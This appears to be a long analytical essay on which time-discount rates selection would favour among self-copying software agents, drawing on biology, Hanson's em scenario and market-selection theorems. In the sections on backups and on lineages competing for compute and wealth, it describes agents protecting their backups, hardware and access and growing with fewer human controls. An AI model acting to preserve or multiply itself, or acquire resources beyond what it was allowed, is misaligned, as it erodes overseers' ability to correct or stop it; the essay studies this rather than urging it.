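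A backup, meaning a stored copy that is not running, also preserves most of what the agent had learned. If the lineage restarts the agent a day after its deletion, it loses whatever the agent learned after the backup and a day of that agent's copying, or about a tenth of a copy at a copying rate of 0.10 a day. The lineage loses more if the hardware is gone too, because the restored agent then needs compute that another copy could have used.

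Selection would therefore seldom favour a copy that protects itself at its lineage's expense. Suppose a task has a 30 percent chance of getting the copy deleted and a 50 percent chance of earning enough compute for one additional copy. Accepting the task adds 0.2 agents to the lineage on average, so lineages whose members accept such tasks should outgrow those whose members refuse them. Selection would instead favour protecting the backups and the hardware and access needed to run them.

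Losing every copy at once is far more serious. Robson and Samuelson compare a population whose members live or die independently with one in which a single random draw each period determines whether all survive or all die. The average chance of survival is the same in both, but the population with independent risks can keep growing, while the one with a shared risk is certain to die out eventually.

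If each of 1,000 agents in a lineage has a separate 4 percent chance of deletion each day, the lineage loses about 40 a day and can easily replace them. If there is instead a 4 percent chance each day of an event that destroys every copy and backup, the lineage has less than a 2 percent chance of lasting 100 days, however many copies it makes. Exact copying makes such an event more likely, because an attack that works on one copy is likely to work on all of them, and a restored backup will have the same weakness.

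## How does a limit on compute change the selected rate?

A population of agents could not keep growing by 6 or 10 percent a day for long. At a rate of 0.06 a day, 1,000 agents would become a billion in about 230 days, and they would probably run out of computers well before that.

Once agents use all the available compute, their population growth rate, r, falls to the growth rate of compute, g, if each agent needs a fixed amount. The global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, so g was about 0.003 a day. If agents also became more efficient, so that the compute each one needs halved every year, r could be about 0.005 a day.

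Growth slows only if agents make fewer copies or if more agents are deleted. Either change lowers r, but more deletion also raises μ, so the discount rate, r + μ, may not fall and agents may not become more patient. Biologists call it density dependence when crowding lowers births or raises deaths once a resource is fully used. Their theorems about it concern plants and animals, so applying them to software is an extrapolation.

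### Waiting for room or deleting the surplus

Suppose 100,000 agents fill a group of data centres, compute grows at a rate of 0.01 a day, and the deletion hazard is 0.001 a day. The operator lets an agent copy itself only when there is free compute. Each day, growth in compute makes room for about 1,000 more agents, and deletions make room for another 100. The agents therefore make about 1,100 copies a day, a copying rate of 0.011. Their discount rate is the growth rate of compute plus the deletion hazard, which is also 0.011 a day.

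Now suppose that every agent copies itself at 0.10 a day whether or not there is room, and the operator deletes the surplus at random. The 100,000 agents make 10,000 copies a day, but compute grows by only enough for 1,000 more agents. The operator deletes the other 9,000, so the hazard rises to 0.09 a day. Adding the population's growth rate of 0.01 gives a discount rate of 0.10 a day.

Both populations grow equally fast, but their members would make very different choices. If agents can copy themselves only when there is room, an agent that could make one copy now should wait 30 days if it could then make at least 1.4 copies. If the operator instead deletes surplus agents at random, the agent should wait only if it could then make at least 20 copies.

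| Growth of compute per day | Discount rate if copying waits for room | Hazard under random deletion | Discount rate under random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.099 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

As g falls to zero, agents that wait for room approach extreme patience only if the hazard is very low, while agents that face random deletion stay as impatient as they were when compute was plentiful. For the waiting agents, a hazard of 0.001 a day gives a discount rate of about 37 percent a year, which makes them no more patient than the people in the experiments that Havranek and colleagues pooled. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, their discount rate would also be 1 percent a year.

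Robson and Samuelson say their analysis also holds for a population at its carrying capacity, the largest number its environment can support. The survival rate in their equations must then be the rate after growth has stopped. This assumes that crowding raises the death rate without changing the birth rate, as random deletion does. Their break-even number of births, Φ, therefore stays at 1.1 for agents that make 0.1 copies a day, however full the data centre is. If crowding instead reduces copying to 0.001 copies a day, Φ falls to 1.001.

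If any member of a lineage can collect a reward, the lineage still discounts it only at the growth rate, g under either policy. The lineage should accept 1.35 copies in 30 days instead of one now, even if the operator deletes 9 percent of its members every day. If compute did not grow, the lineage would not discount such a reward at all.

### Growth rate or lifetime copies?

Two common measures of how well a type does under selection are its growth rate, r, and its lifetime offspring, R₀, which is the average number of offspring an individual has over its whole life, regardless of when it has them. Mylius and Diekmann (1995), in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, show that selection can maximise either of these, or something else, depending on how density dependence acts. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) credit them with showing this first.

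The useful test of which type wins is to add a few members of a new type to a data centre that an established type already fills. Measuring each type on its own would not reveal the winner, because any type that fills a data centre by itself ends up growing at the same rate as compute, g, whatever its habits. *When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) defines fitness as the growth rate of a rare type under the conditions that the established type has created. The newcomers are too few to change how crowded the data centre is. They spread if their growth rate is above zero when the established population is constant in size, or above g when compute is growing.

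The same test explains how selection can maximise lifetime offspring, R₀, in a population of constant size, where each individual leaves exactly one successor on average and R₀ is therefore always 1. Metz and colleagues explain that selection maximises the R₀ a type would have in some fixed set of conditions, such as an empty environment. As better types spread, crowding gets worse until their actual R₀ is back to 1.

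If crowding adds the same death rate for everyone, then

r in a crowded environment = r in an empty environment − extra death rate

Subtracting the same amount from every type does not change their order, so the type that grows fastest with unlimited room also wins in a full environment. If crowding instead multiplies everyone's births by the same fraction φ, then

R₀ in a crowded environment = φ × R₀ in an empty environment

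and the type with the most lifetime offspring wins, provided that the population has stopped growing. If it is still growing at g, each offspring also has to be discounted at g for the parent's age when it is born.

Suppose quick agents start copying at once, at up to 0.10 a day. Learners first spend 20 days learning a client's systems and then copy at up to 0.15 a day, and each new copy has to learn for itself. Apart from crowding, both have a hazard of 0.001 a day. With unlimited compute, quick agents grow at 0.099 a day and learners at about 0.05, because each learner waits 20 days before it starts copying.

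Random deletion lowers both growth rates by the same amount, so the quick agents also outcompete the learners when the data centre is full. The ratio of learners to quick agents halves about every 15 days.

If agents have to wait for free compute to copy themselves, and every attempt has the same chance of finding it, the ranking of quick agents and learners can reverse. Over an average life, a quick agent tries to make 100 copies and a learner tries to make 147. If compute is not growing, only these totals matter, so learners win. If compute is growing, the 20-day delay puts learners at a disadvantage, but they still win as long as 1.5e^(−20(g + 0.001)) is greater than 1, which means compute must grow by less than about 1.9 percent a day.

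Metz and colleagues analyse a similar choice for an organism whose birth rate rises with the age at which it matures. If juveniles and adults both die at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time without crowding, the formulas give a best age at maturity of 5 when crowding reduces births, about 3.1 when it kills at every age equally, and about 2.4 when it kills only juveniles. The age is lowest in the last case because juveniles can escape the extra danger by maturing sooner. Likewise, an operator that made room by deleting agents that were still learning would favour agents that learned less.

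Sometimes neither measure works, because selection maximises a single quantity only under restrictive conditions, as Metz and colleagues prove. They suspect that such quantities appear so often in the literature because of how theorists build their models. For example, a data centre might be short of processors on some days and of memory on others. If one type of agent did better when processors were short and another did better when memory was short, no fixed ranking would predict the winner, and researchers would have to test whether each type could invade the other.

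### Does danger make agents less patient?

When a population can grow freely, the deletion hazard cancels out of the discount rate. Biologists have argued for decades about a closely related result. In 1957 George Williams predicted that animals in more dangerous surroundings would age faster, because a durable body is of little use to an animal that a predator will probably eat soon.

de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, use imaginary bats and mice to show why the prediction fails if there is unlimited room. Both species have five young at each breeding attempt, but 60 percent of bats survive to each attempt and only 20 percent of mice do. The ability to breed a second time raises lifetime offspring by 60 percent in bats and 20 percent in mice, so it looks far more valuable to bats. But safer lives also make the bat population multiply three times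 as much each period, so a late birth loses value three times as fast. The two effects cancel, and a second attempt raises the growth factor by 17 percent in both species.

Under crowding, the effect of extra danger depends on who dies or fails to be born. de Vries and colleagues simulated competition between a type that does not age and a type that ages but has more young, under ten forms of crowding. When crowding killed equally at all ages, extra danger did not change which type won. When crowding reduced births or kept the young from finding a place, extra danger favoured the type that ages, as Williams predicted. When crowding killed adults and spared the young, extra danger favoured the type that does not age. These patterns held whether crowding acted steadily or in sudden bursts. They caution that comparing two types does not rule out exceptions.

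Dańko, Burger and Kozłowski (2017), in *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*, use what they call compensation to explain the case in which danger has no effect. When more individuals die from causes other than crowding, crowding eases and kills fewer.

The same would happen to agents under random deletion. Suppose a security flaw starts to destroy 3 percent of them a day while compute grows by 1 percent a day. The operator then needs to delete only 6 percent a day to make room, so the total hazard is still 0.09 and the discount rate is still 0.10. If agents instead have to wait for room before they copy, nothing offsets the flaw, so the hazard rises from 0.001 to 0.031 and the discount rate from 0.011 to 0.041. Better security therefore makes agents more patient if they have to wait to copy, but not if the operator makes room by deleting agents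 at random.

Compensation could also mislead anyone who tried to test the theory by deleting extra agents. De Vries and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical experiment on fruit flies. If an experimenter kills more flies, the survivors are less crowded and may live longer, so that total mortality hardly changes. The test would have to compare the hazards agents actually faced, not the ones the experimenter meant to impose.

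Williams's prediction has fairly broad support across species. De Vries and colleagues suggest this may be indirect evidence that crowding in nature often affects births and the young. If so, wild populations usually resemble agents that wait for room. Software need not follow the same pattern, because an operator can choose how to make room.

### How operators make room

Agents that buy their own compute, or rent it on long leases, are close to the waiting case. An agent must pay for more compute before it can copy itself, but agents already running keep the compute they have. If agents rent by the day and crowding drives up the price, some running agents can't pay and have to shut down, so the selected discount rate is higher. Two markets with the same prices and growth could therefore favour very different discount rates, depending on the length of the leases.

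A quota on the total number of agents also delays copying until there is room. But if each lineage has its own quota, a lineage that is limited to 50 agents and already has 50 can add a copy only by ending another member, so copying early gains it nothing. Its numbers can grow only as fast as its quota, so selection between lineages largely stops unless the operator gives larger quotas to lineages that do well.

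Eviction, in which the operator removes a running agent to free its compute, counts as deletion only if the agent cannot resume later. Metz and colleagues compare two populations of birds that need nest sites to breed and get them by lottery each spring. Birds that draw no site disappear in one population, while in the other they survive and can try again the next year. Selection favours birds that produce more young in a season in both populations, but the implied discount rates would be quite different.

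A similar daily lottery could allocate 1,000 places in a data centre that is not growing. Each agent with a place makes 0.10 copies a day. If the operator deletes the losers, it deletes about 100 agents a day and the discount rate is about 0.10. If it stores the losers instead, and only 1 in 1,000 agents is lost each day, the number of agents grows until there are about 100 for every place. The average agent then runs one day in 100 and makes 0.001 copies a day, and its discount rate is also 0.001. Agents that spend almost all their time switched off would therefore be far more patient than agents that run constantly until they are deleted. This holds only while there is enough storage.

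An operator might instead delete the oldest agents first, perhaps because they are out of date. This gives the agents a kind of ageing that they would not otherwise have. If compute grows at 0.01 a day, agents copy at 0.10 a day and the hazard from other causes is 0.001 a day, the age limit is about 10.6 days. A new agent should then accept 1.06 copies in five days instead of one now. Under random deletion, it would need 1.65. But no number of copies in 11 days would be enough, because the agent would have been deleted by then.

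Extra danger raises this age limit. If the hazard from other causes were 0.03 instead of 0.001, the operator would not have to delete any copies until about day 12.8. Copies on days 11 and 12 would then have some value, which matches the simulations in which danger favoured the type that does not age.

### Deleting the worst performers

Operators would have little reason to delete agents at random if they could tell which ones were doing badly. The effect of deleting those agents instead on the discount rate depends on why they are doing badly.

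If the operator deletes the worst performers, these may be mostly new copies, because they have not learned their jobs yet. Suppose established agents have a hazard of only 0.001 a day, compute grows at 0.01 a day, and each established agent starts 0.10 copies a day. About 11 percent of the new copies can then survive their trial, so each established agent adds 0.011 lasting copies a day. Its discount rate is therefore 0.011 a day, the same as if copying had to wait for room, even though the operator briefly runs the copies it deletes. De Vries and colleagues note that, in their model, newborns dying is mathematically the same as fewer births.

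Poor performance may also come from bad luck, such as a difficult client. Deletion is then effectively random, and the discount rate is 0.10 a day.

If some lineages are better at their work, deletion has more effect on which lineages survive than on how patient they are. Suppose the hazard of deletion is 0.05 a day for a rare, better lineage and 0.09 for everyone else. If all agents copy at 0.10 a day, the better lineage grows at 0.05. Its discount rate for copies is its growth rate plus its hazard, or 0.10, the same as for the other lineages.

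The better lineage could still have gained by delaying its copies until it had improved. Suppose an agent has to work for ten days without copying to lower its daily hazard from 0.09 to 0.05. If its copies inherit the improvement, its lineage is expected to be larger than one that never stopped copying from 35 days after the work began. If every copy has to repeat the work, the lineage shrinks by about 0.7 percent a day while the others grow by 1 percent.

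The advantage of an inherited improvement would be temporary. Once every remaining lineage had made the same improvement, the operator would still have to delete 9,000 of every 100,000 agents a day. Some agents would still be the worst, even if only slightly, and the average hazard would return to 0.09.

Deleting poor performers could also select against agents that let themselves decline. Random deletion does little to weed out faults that appear only in old agents, but if the operator looks for agents with faults, those that skip maintenance are more likely to be deleted. De Vries and colleagues cite evidence that salmon age more slowly where bears kill many of them and single out the ageing ones. Similarly, selection for heat resistance in a species of worm is associated with longer life. Guppies that face more predators also age more slowly, but researchers do not have the data to explain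 why.

The timing of performance reviews also affects the selected rate. Suppose an operator deletes the agents that earned least in the past 30 days. An agent that starts a 60-day project will have earned nothing from it by its first review, however valuable the project is, so the operator would tend to delete such agents and keep those that chose quicker work. Selection would then favour earning money before the next review, even if compute had stopped growing and established agents were otherwise safe. An operator that wanted patient agents would have to give them credit for unfinished work.

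### When compute stops growing

While compute is filling up, selection should favor a higher discount rate for the time before it is full than for the time after. Suppose agents are copying freely at 0.10 a day and will run out of room in 20 days. After that, they can copy only as room becomes available, with compute growing at 0.01 a day and a hazard of 0.001 a day. An agent should then discount at 0.10 a day for the first 20 days and at 0.011 a day afterwards. It should give up one copy now only if it gets at least about 11.5 copies in 60 days, compared with about 400 if free growth were going to continue and about two if compute were already full. But if compute fills up only once, selection is unlikely to produce agents that anticipate it.

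Once copying has to wait for available compute, agents would have good reason to spend much longer improving before they copy. Suppose an agent's later copying rate is proportional to the number of days it spends learning. By Tannira and Bettencourt's rule, it should learn for about 91 days if compute grows at 0.01 a day, and for 1,000 days if compute stops growing.

However, selection for this patience could be very slow. When compute is not growing and the hazard is 0.001 a day, only one place in 1,000 opens each day. A few learners in a population of quick agents would take about four years to double in number, or about 38 years if the hazard were 0.0001. If operators never deleted any agents, no places would open, and the agents running when compute filled up would keep their places whether or not they were patient. So when compute is full and the hazard is very low, selection favors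 a discount rate near zero but has almost no opportunity to produce it.

Selection also does not favour delay for its own sake when the discount rate is zero. *The biased evolution of generation time* (Verin, Bourg and colleagues, 2015) shows that in a full, stable environment, fast and slow types do equally well if they have the same number of lifetime offspring. Slow types still tend to accumulate by chance, because they reproduce less often and so produce fewer mutants that could replace them. Most of the 400 simulated populations that started halfway between fast and slow ended up close to the slowest possible type.

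Verin and colleagues call this effect turnover bias. It would probably be weak in software, because it depends on changes that happen when individuals reproduce, and exact copying produces few of them. If developers instead changed their agents through monthly updates, slow lineages would change as often as fast ones. Even in Verin and colleagues' biological model, the bias matters most in small populations and when selection is weak.

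A sudden loss of agents would temporarily restore the conditions that favour impatience. *Evolution of Fast and Slow Life Histories in Resource-Constrained Populations with Mass-Mortality Events* (2026) models a crowded population in which rare catastrophes kill a large share of its members. The survivors then multiply until resources are scarce again, and fast types gain more from this recovery.

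For agents that normally have to wait for free compute before copying themselves, a rare catastrophe could outweigh years of selection for patience. Suppose an event destroys 90 percent of the quick agents and 90 percent of the learners but leaves the hardware intact. In the 23 days that quick agents need to multiply tenfold, learners multiply less than fivefold, because most of their new copies are still learning. If compute is not growing, the learners then need more than four years of full hardware to regain the share they lost, so one such event every four years would keep the quick agents ahead.

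## What discount rate does the emulation-economy scenario imply?

A full data centre limits a population of agents only until someone builds another. If the agents built the data centres themselves, compute and population could grow together, and the discount rate would depend on how fast factories could produce hardware. Robin Hanson describes such an economy, in which the agents are emulations, or ems, which are software copies of particular human brains that behave as the originals would. He set out the basic economics in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the society that might result. Calculating a selected discount rate from this scenario means applying biological models to software, so the calculations below are extrapolations.

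### Copying until wages fall

Hanson's 1994 example is an em who works as a contract lawyer. An investor offers to lend a copy of her the money for a new computer brain and body. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to repay the loan and still have a life worth living. The copy already has her training, so it can start work at once. But each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers their wages. Even if most ems refuse to make copies at the lower wage, the few who accept can fill the whole market with their copies.

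By the time ems copied from about 1,000 people compete for jobs, and employers have about 1,000 useful ways to adjust an em's mind, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. He calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

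The economist Bryan Caplan rejects much of the scenario. Writing for Econlib, he calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans but agrees that it would apply to minds that can be copied like software. He expects most ems to be slaves, however, because their makers could choose to copy the most docile brains. Hanson replies that slavery has been rare in history and that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning an em. If ems were slaves, their owners would decide when to make copies, so natural selection would depend much less on the ems' own patience.

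Governments could also keep wages from falling this far by restricting copying. Hanson thinks that would take strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance. A limit on copying would lower the discount rate, just as a quota on agents would.

### From cheap workers to fast growth

People take about two decades to raise and train, but factories could make the hardware for ems as fast as they make other machines. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson added machines that can replace human workers to a standard growth model. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years and that general technology improves by 1 percent a year. In the model, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year without such machines and by 45 percent a year with them, which doubles it every 18 months. If people insist on human workers for some jobs, it doubles every 27 months.

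*The Age of Em* gives a much faster estimate, based partly on how long factories would take to reproduce themselves. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Hanson's figure that factories today need one to three months to make machines comparable to their own. He also considers a 3D printer that can print half of its own parts in three days. If it could print the other half as quickly, it could copy itself in a week, but if that half took ten times as long, it would need five weeks.

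Hanson's other method is to assume that growth will speed up by about as much as it did when people took up farming and when they industrialised. This gives a doubling time between a week and a month. For the rest of the book, he assumes the economy doubles every month.

### The rate per year

An economy that doubles every month grows at a continuous rate of ln 2, or about 0.69, per month, which is 8.3 per year. If the number of ems also doubles every month, the population growth rate, r, is the same. A lineage should then give up one copy now only if it will get at least two in a month, eight in three months, or 4,096 in a year.

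Adding the deletion hazard could raise the rate a lot, because most ems in the scenario are temporary copies that end after a short task. But Hanson expects ems to save and borrow through their clans. A clan is all the copies of one original person, so it is a lineage in the sense used here. If the clan keeps its investments when a temporary copy ends, it should discount at r alone, like any lineage that shares its claims.

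Ems would also age in one respect. Hanson expects their minds to become less flexible with experience, until after a few centuries they can no longer compete with younger ems. An em running at a thousand times human speed would live through three centuries in less than four months. A clan could avoid this ageing by making new copies from an earlier saved version, so ageing need not change its discount rate.

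The number of ems can grow faster than the economy. If wages stay close to the cost of running an em and make up a constant share of output, the number of ems grows at the economy's growth rate plus the rate at which that cost falls. In Hanson's 2001 model, output grows at 0.45 a year and the price of computers falls at 0.35 a year, so the number of machine workers grows at about 0.80 a year. A lineage in that model should discount copies at 0.80 a year but money at only 0.45, because the same money will buy more copies a year later.

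Low wages also affect which lineages can grow. An em that earns only enough to rent its hardware cannot pay for another copy, so a clan that rents can grow only when someone else pays. A clan that owns its hardware and reinvests the rent can double every month. The rate of 8.3 a year therefore applies more reliably to hardware and money than to copies. Hanson made a similar point in 1994, when he expected ems that copied themselves as much as possible to become more numerous at first, but to lose in the long run to those that earned the highest long-term return on copies, skills and leisure.

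### Interest and extreme patience

In the 2001 paper, Hanson assumes that the interest rate is constant under steady growth but does not calculate it. In one case he mentions, all investors have the same pure time preference and logarithmic utility, so a given percentage increase in consumption is worth the same to rich and poor. By a standard result in growth theory, the interest rate then equals pure time preference plus the growth rate of consumption.

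If consumption doubles every month and investors have no pure time preference, the interest rate is 832 percent a year. Even an extremely patient investor would refuse to lend for less, because other investments pay that much. Adding a pure time preference of 2 percent a year would raise the rate only to 834 percent.

Such a high rate would make durable goods much less valuable. At 8.3 a year, a building that earns a constant rent for three months is worth seven-eighths as much as one that earns it forever. Hanson likewise expects buildings and machines in an em economy to be less durable than today's, and single-use products to become more attractive. Slate Star Codex adds that long-distance trade would be rare because goods could lose most of their value in transit.

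### Fast and slow ems

An em can run faster than a human brain if it has more hardware, and Hanson estimates that a typical em would run a thousand times faster. One calendar month would then contain about 83 subjective years, meaning years as the em experiences them. A rate of 8.3 per calendar year is therefore only about 0.83 percent per subjective year. A typical em that waited a month for two copies instead of taking one now would seem very patient, because it would experience the wait as 83 years.

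The thousandfold speed depends on the growth estimate. In an Overcoming Bias post, Hanson argues that ems would run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy, so that their early training would stay useful. If the economy doubled every week, they would have reason to run about four times faster. The discount rate per calendar year would then be much higher, but the rate per subjective year would stay at about 0.7 percent, because the economy would still double about once per subjective century.

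Natural selection acts on how many copies a lineage has at each calendar date, regardless of how much time its members have experienced. But ems, being emulations of human brains, would presumably inherit human impatience and feel it in subjective time. For an em running at a thousand times human speed, a discount rate of only 2 percent per subjective year would equal 2,000 percent per calendar year, continuously compounded. That em would rather spend its money now than put it in an investment that doubles every month.

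Hanson wrote in 1994 that interest rates would seem smaller to fast ems, so saving would be less attractive to them if their values stayed the same. If faster ems could also make wealth grow faster, market interest rates would rise and slower ems would be much more tempted to save.

This explains his suggestion, in *Long Views Are Coming*, that slower ems should control long-term choices. Suppose two clans live on their investments, have logarithmic utility and share a pure time preference of 1 percent per subjective year. Such investors spend wealth at a rate equal to their pure time preference. If ems running at a thousand times human speed control the first clan's spending, that clan spends its wealth at a rate of 10 per calendar year. If ems running at human speed control the second clan's spending, that clan spends its wealth at a rate of only 0.01 per calendar year. The second clan's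 wealth would grow by a factor of 2.3 every month relative to the first's, although both have the same preferences.

The controllers cannot run too slowly. Because the economy would double every month, a controller running at a thousandth of human speed would have only 44 minutes of thinking time per doubling. Hanson expects managers to run fast because they have many tasks to coordinate. A clan might therefore leave daily decisions to fast managers and let slow ems decide how much to save. The slow ems would still have to require a return of 8.3 a year on new projects, since the clan could earn that much elsewhere.

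Slow ems could also live very cheaply. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, and Slate Star Codex describes how a retired em could slow down until its interest covered its costs. At an interest rate of 8.3 a year, an em could retire at human speed on savings equal to 44 days of running costs. But if a clan of such retirees spent all its interest, its wealth would not grow, and its share of the economy would halve every month.

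### Could an economy double every month?

In his Econlib review (2016), Caplan calls the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He points to bottlenecks such as zoning, other regulation and scarce natural resources, and notes that slow humans would have to do any crucial task that ems did badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the current growth rate. Elsewhere on Econlib, he says the world economy will never double in a year.

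Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have made the same argument before farming and before industry. Obstacles probably delayed those changes, but people eventually overcame them, and his book is about what happens afterwards. He adds in *Caplan Debate Status* that growth rates have already jumped more than fiftyfold twice. Caplan answers, also on Econlib, that an economy that keeps doubling every month must overcome bottlenecks at an ever faster pace. In a comment, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Caplan which part of the infrastructure could not double in a year with sufficiently advanced technology, such as machines that build things molecule by molecule.

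Caplan is right that two earlier jumps are weak evidence about the size of a third. The factory estimates are also fragile, because the slowest-growing essential input limits overall growth. If power stations could double only once a year and ems found no substitute for them, hardware growth would eventually slow to that rate, and the discount rate would fall from 8.3 to 0.69 a year. But Caplan's own limit is hard to defend as a limit on agents, because their hardware can grow much faster than the rest of the economy for a while.

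Monthly doubling could not last long. A reader of Overcoming Bias calculated that if growth meant only using more atoms, the economy would use up the Milky Way in less than 19 years. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it. When growth slows, r will fall too.

An era that short would leave selection little time to remove small mistakes. A lineage that grew 1 percent more slowly than its rivals, at a rate of 8.23 instead of 8.32 a year, would lose only about 15 percent of its relative size in two years. One that grew 10 percent more slowly would lose about 80 percent. Typical ems would experience two thousand years in that time, but the economy would double only 24 times. Selection could remove very impatient clans and still leave a wide range of discount rates among the rest.

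### How fast is AI compute growing?

Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which is a continuous growth rate of 1.10 a year, or a doubling about every 7.6 months. If the number of agents grew at that rate, a lineage should discount copies at 1.10 a year. That rate is far above the growth rate of the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years according to Hanson, but less than a seventh of the rate in *The Age of Em*.

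| What is growing | Doubling time | Discount rate per year | Copies in a year that match one now |
|---|---|---|---|
| World economy today | 15 years | 0.046 | 1.05 |
| World economy at twice today's rate | 7.5 years | 0.092 | 1.10 |
| Machine workers in Hanson's 2001 model | 10 months | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| AI compute in 2025 | 7.6 months | 1.10 | 3 |
| Economy in *The Age of Em* | 1 month | 8.3 | 4,096 |

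The tripling counts only hardware. If the compute each agent needs also halved in a year, the number of agents could grow sixfold, a continuous growth rate of 1.79 a year. To match the growth in *The Age of Em* with hardware that only triples each year, the compute each agent needs would have to fall by a factor of about 1,400 every year.

But efficiency gains do not always produce more agents. If developers use the gains to run larger, more capable models, each agent may need as much compute as before. The discount rate on copies would then stay at 1.10.

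Hardware may not keep tripling either. Compute can grow this much faster than the economy only if it gets cheaper or takes a growing share of spending, and that share cannot rise forever. If the share stayed constant and computer prices halved every two years, as Hanson assumed in 2001, compute would grow at only about 0.39 a year. A lineage would then discount copies at 0.39 a year if each agent's need for compute stayed the same. Growth could approach the pace of *The Age of Em* only if agents sped up the construction of chip factories and power stations as well as the work done on computers.

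## Does competition for wealth leave only the most patient?

Someone has to buy or rent hardware before a new copy can run. If agents pay for their own hardware, the lineage whose wealth grows fastest can eventually run the most copies. Economists have studied what makes one investor's wealth outgrow another's, and their main results favour extreme patience.

In economics, market selection is the shift of wealth towards the investors whose holdings grow fastest. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, stress that their models of it are economic and not biological, since wealth changes hands but investors do not reproduce. Software agents could use wealth to make copies of themselves, which would make market selection much more like biological selection, but applying the models' theorems to such agents is an extrapolation.

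### Which investors survive

Hanson's early argument for maximal patience rested on a 1992 paper by Blume and Easley. Each trader in that paper follows a saving rule, which sets how much of its wealth to reinvest, and a portfolio rule, which divides that money among assets. If one trader's rules make its expected share of total wealth grow faster than anyone else's, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader can achieve this by saving at least as large a fraction of its wealth as any rival does and dividing its money among assets according to the true odds.

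But a high saving rate is poor evidence of patience, so later papers started from preferences. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, compared traders with the same discount factor, the weight they give to the next period relative to the present. If some of them predict accurately, only those traders survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, also let discount factors differ. They found that, under certain assumptions, survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs.

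A survival index combines the two:

s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here β is the trader's discount factor, p is the true probability of an outcome, and q is the probability the trader gives it. The sum over all possible outcomes is zero for a trader with accurate beliefs and positive for anyone else. A trader whose index is lower than a rival's vanishes, meaning its consumption shrinks towards zero. If everyone has accurate beliefs, only the most patient survive.

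The theorem assumes complete markets, in which traders can bet on any event or insure against it. It also assumes bounded resources, meaning the total available never grows without limit or shrinks to nothing. The traders live forever and each discount the future at a constant rate.

Traders keep trading until the same prices suit all of them. If traders i and j both have accurate beliefs, this requires

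u′(cᵢ)/u′(cⱼ) = k(βⱼ/βᵢ)^t

where c is a trader's consumption in period t, u′ is the value to that trader of a little more of it, and k is a constant. If j is more patient, the right-hand side grows without limit. Trader j cannot consume more than everything there is, so u′(cⱼ) cannot fall to zero. The value of a little more consumption to trader i must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if i's consumption goes to zero. Traders' attitudes to risk affect how fast this happens, but not who vanishes.

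### A difference of one percentage point

Suppose two agents start with equal wealth, have accurate beliefs and have logarithmic utility (u′ = 1/c). If their discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98, the ratio of the patient agent's consumption to the other's grows by a factor of 0.99/0.98 every period. This ratio doubles about every 68 periods and grows more than 25,000-fold in 1,000 periods.

The gap opens because the two agents spend at different rates, as do the clans run by fast and slow ems. The patient agent spends 1 percent of its wealth each period and the impatient agent spends 2 percent. At first the impatient agent consumes twice as much. After 68 periods they consume equal amounts, but the patient agent is twice as rich. After 1,000 periods, the impatient agent owns about 0.004 percent of their combined wealth.

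If total resources are constant, the interest rate starts at about 1.7 percent a period, between the two agents' discount rates, and falls towards 1 percent as the patient agent comes to own nearly everything. At 1 percent, the patient agent's wealth stays constant and the impatient agent's shrinks by about 1 percent a period.

*Asset Market Dynamics in Equilibrium Models* finds that in a market of agents with logarithmic utility, only the most patient eventually remain. Hayashi (2020) describes a similar result for an economy that accumulates capital. As the return on capital falls, every household except the most patient is ruined, whatever it earned or owned at the start. Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that society would divide into two classes in this way, and later economists confirmed it.

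### Owners that never die

When the traders are people, assuming that they live forever is only a convenience. Human fortunes pass to heirs, who divide them and may be less patient than whoever built them. A family that splits its fortune between two heirs every 30 years needs growth of 2.3 percent a year for each heir to inherit as much as the previous generation did. Hanson's *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* mentions the familiar pattern of families going from rags to riches and back to rags in three generations.

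A lineage of agents that do not age could avoid these losses. No death would force it to divide its fortune, and any copy it gave wealth to would have the same saving habits. People also tend to spend more as they get richer, but an agent needs only enough to keep running. Suppose an agent owns 100 servers, runs on one and rents out the other 99. If each rented server earns a tenth of its price in a year, the agent can buy 9.9 more, so its holdings grow by 9.9 percent. Once it owns 10,000 servers, its own running costs hardly matter and its holdings grow by almost 10 percent.

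If copies could earn more than the rent, the agent could run copies on its servers instead of renting the servers out. Each copy would then add to the lineage's income, so selection for wealth would also favor lineages with more copies.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect patience to matter more for human investors too. In the past, a larger stock of machines made workers relatively scarce and raised wages, which limited how far wealth could concentrate. If AI and robots could do all the work, more machines would no longer have this effect. In a note introducing the essay, Patel imagines the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated investors in AI controlling all the galaxies.

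### Hanson's long view

Hanson uses no formal model but reaches a similar conclusion about organisations. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he predicts a "Long View Day", when the dominant actors will start to care about the distant future and plan for it effectively. He thinks this requires little coordination, because each firm, nation or religion gains from learning to plan further ahead. He suggests that if people prove too short-sighted, we could create organisations with fewer human controls and let competition select the ones that take the best long views. He points to research on investment organisations that are free to reinvest everything they own. A lineage of software agents could be such an organisation.

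Hanson doubts that long life is enough to make an agent patient, since even immortals can put the short run first. His prediction depends on competition lasting long enough to replace impatient agents.
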